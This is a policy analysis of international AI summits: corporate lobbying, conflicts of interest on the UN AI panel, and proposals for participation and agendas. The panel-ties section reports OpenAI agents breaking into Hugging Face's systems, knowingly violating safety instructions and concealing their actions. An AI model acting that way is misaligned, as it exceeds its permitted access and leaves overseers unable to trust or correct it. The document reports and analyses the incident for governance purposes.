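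| Concentration of power | A danger, especially if a few people control very capable AI | The root of the problem | A reason not to restrict models to a few firms | Anthropic wants rivals to be free to coordinate |
| Open release | Restrict the most dangerous models | "Open" can hide dependence on large firms | Generally in favour | Nvidia in favour; Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed |

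Bengio and Russell are closer to Amodei than to Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast AI should be developed. Bengio, Russell and Amodei all think that the next few years are unusually dangerous and that extra time would help. But Amodei would keep building more capable systems under supervision, while the statement that Bengio and Russell signed would forbid the most capable ones for now. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Nvidia on this issue, though for different reasons and without its financial interest in selling chips.

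The alliances are similar on open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run or change it. Bengio wants to restrict the open release of the most dangerous models because nobody can recall a model once it is published, and users can strip out its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more that only a few firms will have capable AI. Huang also favours openness, and Nvidia gains customers when more people run their own models. The AI Now Institute, which doesn't fit on either side, argues that companies use flimsy definitions of "open" while keeping control of the computing power everyone else needs.

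The AI Now Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor are all concerned about corporate power, which puts them at odds with part of Amodei's plan. He wants competition law relaxed so that leading companies can agree on how fast to advance. People who think those companies are already too powerful will see this as the start of a cartel. Licensing also favors large companies, because they can more easily afford the paperwork. To address this, Bengio proposes applying the toughest rules only to exceptionally capable models, which few small firms can afford to build.

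Independent researchers and AI companies agree most on outside testing, at least in principle, but the companies differ from one another more than their shared language suggests. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are public officials with legal powers, whereas a company invites an AI evaluator in and could presumably ask it to leave. A further problem under the Accord is that the company pays its auditor. Russell and the Ada Lovelace Institute would give the final decision to a regulator, and Amodei's November proposal moves him closer to their position and further from that of Meta, his fellow signatory.

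Researchers who put present harms first get the least support from the companies. Amodei names economic disruption as a serious risk, but his five elements, like the Accord and OpenAI's proposed limits, are mainly about frontier models going wrong. None of them would help a worker fired by an algorithm. A summit host that relied on company proposals for its agenda in 2027 would be most likely to miss discrimination and surveillance.

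### What companies said and what they lobbied for

Public statements are cheap, so it is worth comparing them with what companies did when legislators had a particular bill in front of them.

Anthropic's record is mostly consistent with its statements. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate dropped the next month by 99 votes to 1. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the Californian law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did. When New York's legislature passed a tougher first version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it too broad and risky for smaller companies.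 The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

OpenAI's lobbying differed more from its statements. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. As OpenAI argued, this would have avoided duplication, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement substitute for a state law. In April 2026 the company supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters such as those killing 100 or more people, provided the developers had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Wired reported both companies' positions, OpenAI's in *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths or Financial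 Disasters* (2026).

Five months after supporting that bill, Altman was calling for a slower pace. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to "revisit past assumptions". That explanation is believable, since the hacking incidents happened in between. But people who spoke to Curi and Fried said members of Congress from both parties were frustrated that companies welcomed the idea of regulation and then gave little help with the details. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said he had lost trust in OpenAI after it withdrew from a hearing. A senior Democratic aide called the company accessible and straightforward about disagreements, but found the whole industry slow and indecisive.

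Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state AI regulation and campaigned against Bores, before he and Altman proposed the capability limits in November. The donations were personal, but a state legislator could still learn more from them than from the November proposal about how he would respond to a strict bill.

Nvidia's lobbying closely matches its public position. It fought the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. Meta set up its own political groups in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. A year later Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, which promises safety but gives no state or regulator new powers.

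### Are distant dangers a distraction?

Many researchers who put present harms first suspect that companies talk about human extinction to avoid rules on what their products do now. In their view, such talk makes a product sound powerful, draws attention to systems that don't exist yet, and makes the companies seem like the only ones who know enough to help. The 2023 open letter to Rishi Sunak made a similar charge about the Bletchley summit.

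There is some evidence, in one case, that a company both warned about the dangers of advanced AI and resisted rules on present harms. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reports, from documents TIME obtained, that in 2022 OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its own as "high risk" under the AI Act. That label brings strict duties, which dealt largely with present harms such as discrimination in hiring. When TIME published the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

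In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If companies talked about distant dangers mainly to deflect regulation, they should have welcomed rules about those dangers, which would have cost them little at the time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang doesn't fit that theory either, because he resists regulation by arguing that the warnings are exaggerated. Companies have opposed rules both with and without warning of catastrophe, so such warnings can't be essential to their opposition.

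Lobbying on present harms also doesn't clearly separate companies that warn about extinction from those that dismiss the idea, because trade associations lobby on behalf of both. In 2025, technology trade associations opposed AB 1064, a California bill to restrict chatbots that could harm children, and Newsom vetoed that bill too.

The most common reply to the charge that companies invented or exploit the fear of existential risk is that many academics with no company to protect share it, including Bengio and Russell. In the UCL survey, academics and company researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main concern. This answers the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they never exploit it, since an executive can use a scientist's sincere warning for self-serving reasons. The policies Bengio and Russell ask for are better evidence against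 the charge, because licences, recalls and the power to halt development would cost companies far more than the voluntary steps in the Accord.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms. In their experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were shown different kinds of news about AI. Those who read about existential threats became more worried about them but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained the greater concern.

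A person can worry about two kinds of harm at once, but a summit has limited time to discuss them. Bletchley's organisers had two days and spent most of them on frontier AI. The unions objected to that use of time, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't measure. The Accord is the clearer recent case of present harms being neglected. Its signatories addressed weapons and hacking but left out jobs, bias and children, and they accepted no enforceable duty even on weapons or hacking.

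## How independent the independent researchers are

Researchers who work outside AI companies can still depend on them. Companies pay for university research, lend computing time and decide who may test their models, and some large donors to research on AI risk have also put money into AI companies. If these ties shape what academics ask for, a summit host could invite many academics and still hear mainly what companies or donors want to discuss.

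### What a tie can change

A tie can affect which questions a researcher asks or what they conclude. The effect on questions is harder to spot because every resulting paper may be accurate.

Company grants probably have their greatest effect on which questions researchers study. A company that sells language models has good reason to fund research on making them more reliable, but little reason to fund a study of the workers who label its data. A professor who wants the company's money will propose the reliability project, and may word a critical finding gently in the hope of a second grant. Free computing time has a similar effect because it lets researchers run experiments on large models, which draws them away from work such as interviewing people whose loan applications an algorithm rejected.

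People who test the newest models usually need the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse the next request. Before the Bletchley summit, the campaign group The Citizens (2023) raised this concern about Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which expected "early or priority access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But a tester who turns down access on principle can say very little about a closed model.

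Consultants who sign confidentiality agreements may be unable to publish something important they learn about a company. Researchers who own shares in a company have a direct interest in what they conclude, since a licensing law or a pause could lower the shares' value, and former employees often keep their shares. The Citizens pointed out that Paul Christiano, who advised the Taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and said it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented the same investigation as evidence that private interests might unduly influence the group, but the evidence was about the members' backgrounds, not their decisions.

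Leaving a company doesn't always free someone to criticise it. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. People who hope to work for a company also have a reason to avoid criticising it, and declaration-of-interest forms don't cover such hopes.

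Some researchers work in both industry and academia, which makes them hard to categorize on a guest list. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford University, so a summit host could list him under either.

The most indirect tie between researchers and AI companies is through donors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker on Bletchley's guest list, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Both donors helped fund LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, launched in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. Such donors may gain influence or money when a company succeeds, but they have also paid for much of the research arguing that these companies are dangerous. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence. Their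 money therefore seems more likely to steer researchers from present harms towards severe risks than to make them kinder to companies.

### How common the ties are

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry funds AI research so heavily that commercial applications crowd out work on AI's effects on society.

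Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's presence in AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. About 70% of people finishing AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

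These figures are several years old, and they cover jobs, co-authorship and model-building but not how many professors have a company grant or own shares. They suggest that the hope of a company job is a common tie to industry, because most doctoral students in the field will end up working for a company.

There is better evidence from medicine on whether a study's funding is linked to its conclusions. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies according to who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and the usual checks on a study's quality didn't explain the gap.

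That result may not carry over to AI policy, because a drug trial tests a product the sponsor sells, whereas a paper on licensing could help one AI company and hurt another. In the UCL survey, academics and company researchers gave similar answers even on training data, where the companies' money was at stake. But the survey grouped people by employer, so a professor with a company grant counted as an academic. To test this properly, researchers would need to collect policy papers on the same question, have people score the recommendations without seeing the authors' names or funding, and then compare the scores by funding source.

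### The dispute over the UN panel

In September 2026, funding ties became a public controversy over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body that the Paris signatories had supported. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members in February from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

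On 21 September the panel published its first short brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Four days later, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

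A tie to someone who funded OpenAI is weaker than a payment from OpenAI itself. Acknowledging a conflict of interest also means accepting that an interest could affect someone's judgement, not that it did. But the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of such conflicts may undermine a report however competent its authors are.

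The panel's rules require members to disclose their interests but do little to help outsiders check those disclosures. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Members must keep doing so after their appointment. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these declarations, and it has no rule on recusal (stepping aside from work in which one has an interest).

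Negotiators made the duty to disclose conflicts of interest firmer but possibly narrower. An early draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A later draft (United Nations, 2025) required disclosure but dropped those four words. A perceived conflict is one that looks bad to outsiders, whether or not it has any effect, and a tie to a company's donor could easily be one.

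The UN's *FAQ* on the panel cites the disclosure requirement as a safeguard of impartiality, but the UN's *Panel Members* page has only short biographies. Bengio's entry names LawZero but not its donors, so readers would have to look elsewhere to check the Byline Times allegation.

The biographies show that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. A fifth is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds its own language models. The resolution allows up to two members from the same employer. The UN nevertheless calls all 40 independent, because they serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise covers orders from an employer, but it doesn't require members to give up their salaries or shares.

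Governments also worried about the panel's independence. When its members were appointed, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, which richer countries strongly opposed. Both groups wanted to protect it from large technology companies, but they couldn't agree on detailed procedures. The panel's leaders therefore have to write its rules, whereas governments set the conflict-of-interest policy for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

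The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, lists four donors to the panel, none of which is an AI company: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the eBay founder's philanthropy.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the UN had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or any of the members' declarations. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published their article, Tech Policy Press, has also received Omidyar money. Both facts appear below the article. Despite that funding, the site published a complaint about how the UN reports Omidyar's support.

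### Whether the ties changed what the panel wrote

The panel's brief on OpenAI reflects badly on the company. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed and that safeguards were falling behind the abilities of AI models. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Anyone trying to protect an investment in OpenAI would have been unlikely to publish these findings as world leaders gathered in New York.

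Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) saw a subtler benefit to companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued that the panel had treated a company's poor security and oversight as a technical mystery about the model. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do. The developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to focus on the company's legal liability, which wouldn't depend on settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

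This criticism is partly fair. The panel discussed liability but stressed the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and deciding what counts as reasonable care. But it also traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", not to the model alone.

Members' existing views explain the panel's emphasis on losing control of AI more simply than donor influence does. Bengio was already warning about severe risks in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's priorities matched the research interests of some of its best-known members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. Donors tend to fund people who already share their concerns, so a researcher's views may attract funding rather than result from it. Funding can still matter, because researchers whose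 views appeal to donors get more staff, publish more papers and receive more invitations than those whose views do not.

### The Oxford memo

The Oxford-led memo on the future of the summits shows how little co-authorship with company employees can prove about researchers' independence. Two of its authors work for Google DeepMind, and the others include academics and staff of safety institutes in France and Beijing. The memo recommends including leading AI companies in the summits' core discussions. Google DeepMind would presumably be one of those companies, so it had something to gain.

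But there is also an obvious argument for the recommendation, since companies build the systems the summits are supposed to discuss. One of the other authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies harshly. Velasco and colleagues also state that, with so many authors, being named on the memo doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation. The DeepMind authors may have suggested the idea or joined a group that already held it. The list of names doesn't show which, though successive drafts might. The list does give everyone's employer, so readers can at least take the interest into account.

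Bengio, who also co-wrote the memo, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. None of these roles ties him to a company, but agreement among the three groups is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no members.

### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

A host or panel could exclude everyone with a company tie. This rule would be easy to explain and would remove the most direct conflicts of interest. Disclosure alone does not remove them, since a Meta employee who declares a Meta salary still receives it. Readers may also not know how much to discount that person's advice.

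Excluding people with company ties would have drawbacks, though. The biographies of 11 of the UN panel's 40 members mention a job at a company or a business that the member runs or founded, not counting Ressa's news company, Rappler. Five of the 11 are the employees of large firms already mentioned, and a sixth founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a Chinese research laboratory. The other five run or helped found much smaller ventures, such as Lelapa AI, co-founded by the South African professor Vukosi Marivate. Removing all 11 would leave the panel with five African members instead of eight. Any professors with company grants would remain, so the panel still wouldn't be free of ties.

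Knowledge of the newest systems is also concentrated in companies. The panel wrote in its July report that expertise in evaluating AI is found mostly where AI is built, and that most countries can't properly assess the most capable models. Even experts with no ties to AI companies would have to rely on what developers publish. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel itself relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, after warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

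The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* describes a wider danger, that governments have authority over AI but companies have the technical ability. It calls for clearer rules on how companies take part and how governments hold them to account. Officials would still lack knowledge if they kept companies at a distance.

Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues prefer the European agency's approach, together with a conflict-of-interest committee, rules on recusal and a balance of interests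 in each author team.

Publishing a declaration of interests lets journalists and rival experts check it, while a confidential review may encourage people to reveal more. Neither works well without a rule for handling the conflicts declared. Three members of the panel had employers with a stake in its brief on OpenAI, because Microsoft is a major investor in the company and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Under a recusal rule, those members could have explained to their colleagues how AI agents work without helping to write the conclusions.

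Britain barred people with "big commercial interests" from writing the Bletchley scientific report. Such a rule makes more sense for a small group of writers than for a summit with hundreds of guests, because each writer has more influence over the text than a guest has over the summit. But not every interest can be measured. A shareholding is fairly easy to value, while access to an AI model has no price, though it may help a researcher's career more than a large grant.

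## Proposals for choosing participants and setting agendas

A conflict-of-interest rule can settle who writes a scientific report, but a summit host also has to decide which governments, companies and charities to invite and who sets the agenda. So far, each host has set its own rules for these decisions. The Oxford-led memo on the future of the summits offers the most detailed plan for changing this.

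Velasco and colleagues start from a trade-off. A summit that invites every country has more legitimacy, by which they mean that people widely accept it as fair, representative and entitled to decide. But a smaller group can agree on something specific more easily.

### Four ways to choose participants

The memo's models mostly concern governments, and each strikes the balance in a different place.

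| Model | Who takes part | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's choice | Whoever the host invites, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Quick decisions and a guest list that suits the subject | A different group each year, and suspicions of favouritism |
| Membership by criteria | A set group of countries that meet agreed conditions | Continuity, focused talks and firmer promises | Domination by a few powerful states |
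| Core group with guests | Permanent members, plus countries the host invites | Continuity with some variety | Tension between members and guests |
| Universal entry | Any country that wants to come | The widest legitimacy | Slow decisions, weak texts and an agenda that grows too broad |

The summits held so far fit the trade-off between more signatories and a stronger text fairly well. The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration and contains far less about risk. But the Indian government had different priorities from the British one, so the number of signatories may not be the reason the text is weaker.

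Someone has to choose the criteria for criteria-based membership, even though it sounds the most objective of the four models. Velasco and colleagues suggest considering a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its pool of experts and its progress on regulation. In one table they also list computing power, followed by a question mark.

### Four ways to set an agenda

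Under the current host-led model, one government chooses the subjects and has a strong incentive to make the meeting a success. It can also drop whatever its predecessor left unfinished. In Seoul, governments planned to set shared thresholds for severe risks, but the plan lapsed this way in Paris.

In parallel workstreams, groups of specialists develop their own recommendations and pass them to governments. The G20, a forum of large economies, has separate groups for business, unions and civil society, and France's working groups before the Paris summit were similar. This lets many more people contribute, but the groups may talk only among themselves, and governments can ignore their recommendations.

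The third model comes from the European Union, where the three countries that hold successive Council presidencies agree on a joint 18-month programme. If three successive summit hosts did the same, campaigners and companies would know the agenda in advance and could prepare. Each host would give up some freedom to respond to events, and the largest of the three might dominate.

The last model is an international steering committee that sets long-term priorities. It could include people from outside government, which would add legitimacy, but its members might struggle to agree, and one interest group might capture the committee.

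The Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that France and Canada launched and the OECD now hosts, has tried a committee of this kind. Velasco and colleagues warn that such a committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members are "merely token participants" with no real influence on decisions. They give no examples, but Lucia Velasco co-chaired the partnership and sat on its steering committee, so she had seen one firsthand. A committee seat is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the committee's rules also specify what members can decide.

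### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend dividing the summit into two tracks. In the governance track, leading AI states would negotiate over advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best ones today. In the public-benefit track, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public and how it affects society.

The governance track would have most of the power. A steering committee of its members would keep a multi-year roadmap, and three successive hosts would plan together. Any political declarations would focus on advanced AI. The host alone would set the agenda for the public-benefit track, which could still produce other results.

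The memo lists 16 likely members of the governance track: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit. Switzerland isn't on the list either. Only members could bid to host, so Switzerland might not have been eligible to host the 2027 summit, even though the memo favours neutral venues.

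Leading AI companies would also join the governance track. One objection is that this would put them close to the most important negotiations, while rights groups and unions would have to make their case in the other track. Velasco and colleagues don't bar civil society from the governance track, and they want experts to advise on the roadmap, but companies are the only group outside government that they offer a permanent place there.

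They argue that no other international forum deals only with the most capable AI systems, so a broader summit would lose what makes the series useful. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They add that countries with fewer resources can already raise wider questions about AI at the UN and elsewhere. They also argue that leaving out the handful of companies that build advanced AI could make the discussions less well informed and the results harder to put into practice.

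These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't explain why others should be absent. Observers don't sign anything, so a few from universities and unions wouldn't make it harder for 16 members to agree. They might make it harder to talk frankly about security flaws, but competing companies pose a similar problem, and a host could close those sessions.

It is also unclear how much power the companies would have. In one passage they have observer status. In the summary, they have that status only if members have to be countries, and a table of recommendations includes companies in the group responsible for "in-depth discussions and decision-making". The difference matters because members of this track would choose future hosts and supply the steering committee. Even observers could have considerable influence if they saw drafts of a declaration months before the summit.

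How subjects are divided between the tracks could matter as much as how guests are. Discrimination, surveillance and job losses would mostly belong in the public-benefit track, where a host could leave them off the agenda. Velasco and colleagues worry that taking on general problems such as misinformation would draw the summits into arguments about regulating social media. They concede that a separate track for advanced AI may create artificial divisions. For example, a system that unfairly rejects job applicants may run on the same model that governments are testing to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

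### What civil society groups want instead

The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance describe a "participation paradox" at the summits and propose bringing the tracks together. Hickok and colleagues call for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate in the same sessions. Like the Oxford memo, they say the series needs more continuity between hosts, and they criticise its lack of a secretariat.

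In May 2026 the two organisations held the online workshop where Swiss officials described their early plans. The Global Network Initiative published the participants' requests, which were more practical than most criticism of the summits.

One proposal would give civil society a formal way to help set the agenda and have the host explain how it had used each contribution. This would be a small burden on the host, which could still reject a popular proposal but would have to give a reason in public. France doesn't appear to have done so after the Paris consultations.

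Participants from the Global Majority called paid travel and help with visas a prerequisite. Others asked for remote access across time zones and material in languages besides English. However, paying for travel to the summit itself would do little to help people change its declaration, since officials settled the Paris and New Delhi texts before the guests arrived. Paying for people to attend preparatory meetings would give them more influence.

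Travel funding also isn't enough, because countries without computing power, research funding or technical expertise struggle to influence AI governance even when they attend. Komaitis and Hickock (2025) describe this problem in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, written after an earlier workshop in Geneva. Health, education and agriculture ministries are also often missing from international discussions, although AI affects their work directly.

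The May workshop proposed a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. One model was the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records. Another was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which publishes what oil and mining companies pay to governments.

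A register of commitments may be the most useful of the proposals. METR already keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks, but no official body had to report that several Seoul signatories had missed their deadline. A register would also have covered the governments that let their own plan for risk thresholds lapse. It could discourage some companies and governments from making precise promises, but vague promises would be easier to spot when listed beside the others.

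The workshop participants' wishes about substance are harder to reconcile with the trade-off in the Oxford memo. Every regional group wanted human rights at the centre of the summit, and the Latin American group wanted enforceable language. More than 90 governments endorsed a New Delhi text that left out human rights, and some of them would probably refuse to sign one that met these wishes. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the roughly 65 participants can't speak for civil society as a whole.

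### Evidence from open forums

Both organisations recommend learning from the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN set up after a world summit in 2005. Anyone can register for its annual meeting. An advisory group from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community helps choose the sessions, many of which come from an open call. Working groups continue between meetings, and participants in the May workshop wanted the AI summits to copy this.

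The forum shows that an open process can last two decades, but it doesn't negotiate binding rules. Governments have less reason to control who attends a meeting when they won't be asked to sign anything. The forum is therefore better evidence for an open programme than for letting outsiders help draft a declaration.

NETmundial, a meeting on internet governance that Brazil hosted in 2014, is a closer precedent for joint drafting. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners worked on a non-binding statement together and finished it in two days. Russia, Cuba and India withheld their support. Joint drafting is therefore possible, but a host that wants every major power to sign may consider it too risky.

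Komaitis and Hickock add that habits of cooperation in internet governance had decades to develop. Governments are trying to create similar arrangements for AI while companies invest enormous sums and states compete for military advantage.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, comes closest to universal entry. La Télé reported several thousand participants from more than 170 countries. Governments had promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to hold a dialogue "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders". Companies, researchers and civil society can all take part under that wording, but it doesn't specify which of them can speak.

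That total gives little information about the balance between companies and independent researchers. The Dialogue shared a week and a venue with two other large events, AI for Good and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's announcement, *Geneva AI Governance Week*. The union, which represents national parliaments, was trying to make sure there was also a place for legislators, who would have to pass any binding rules that followed.

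The General Assembly asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to summarize the discussion, and no government has to sign the summary. It can therefore include disagreements that negotiators would delete from a declaration, but it does not bind anyone to anything.

Even at this meeting, some governments wanted a more open process. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. He called for processes that truly include all these groups, and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. Switzerland will have to meet the same standard at its own summit. Rösti also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats from AI.

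### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

At the end of the New Delhi summit, Swiss ambassador Schneider said that his government had not yet chosen a focus and would develop one "together with you all" (*From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). He described the Swiss as facilitators who would build on existing forums. Less than six months later, the Federal Council announced the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

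On 1 April, ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, hosted a workshop in Zurich at the government's invitation to help prepare for the Geneva summit. About 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society attended, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Schneider and another Swiss ambassador moderated it, so participants spoke directly to the organisers. The workshop was by invitation only, but anyone could send written suggestions through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace sent the resulting report to the Swiss government's consultation platform on 13 April. The report grouped the suggestions by theme and didn't attribute them to named people.

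That timing gave outsiders a better chance to influence the agenda than they had before Bletchley, because the Swiss asked for ideas before they chose the subject. It is less clear whether the ideas made a difference, because when the Swiss Federal Council announced the theme and priorities in August, it didn't explain which suggestions it had accepted. The two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, don't mention human rights, although the May workshop had put rights first. The government's plan of June 2025, published by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, had also said the summit could highlight the importance of international law and fundamental rights. Rights could still be covered under "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", but nothing requires it.

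The guest categories are equally broad. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society, but reserves no fixed share of places for any of them. Before the summit, a series of events called "Road to Geneva" will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one approved event, a conference on 10 November about how countries caught between American and Chinese AI could depend less on either. These events can still influence the sessions and the declaration, but the Swiss government had already chosen the theme when it announced the series.

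Plans for the Geneva summit have included Swiss business from the start. In June 2025 the Swiss government said it would work with partners from the scientific and business communities. The association digitalswitzerland announced in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that it is now an official partner and is planning a large side event. In *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, it also says its national plan for AI will be "instrumental" in shaping the agenda.

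That may be an exaggeration, since a partner has good reason to advertise its importance. But the Federal Council's promise that sponsors won't influence the agenda covers only financial contributions, so a partner could give advice without breaking it. Publishing the official partners' proposals alongside suggestions from researchers and campaigners would let outsiders compare how successful each group was.

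Switzerland is also following a loose version of the three-host model. It worked closely with India on its offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council, and Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Swiss officials told the May workshop that they wanted more continuity between summits without duplicating the UN's work. The three hosts don't appear to have published a shared roadmap, the part of the Oxford plan that would let others hold them accountable. In November, a senior Swiss diplomat invited European states and their partners to join the preparations, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported.

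### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it for a separate agreement on AI. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and set out four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) calls guardrails:

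- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 has a fixed membership of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes 12 of the 16 likely members of the Oxford memo's governance track, as well as countries the memo left out, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Because membership is fixed, Burnham doesn't have to decide which governments to invite, but as president he has a lot of influence over what they discuss, much as Rishi Sunak did before Bletchley.

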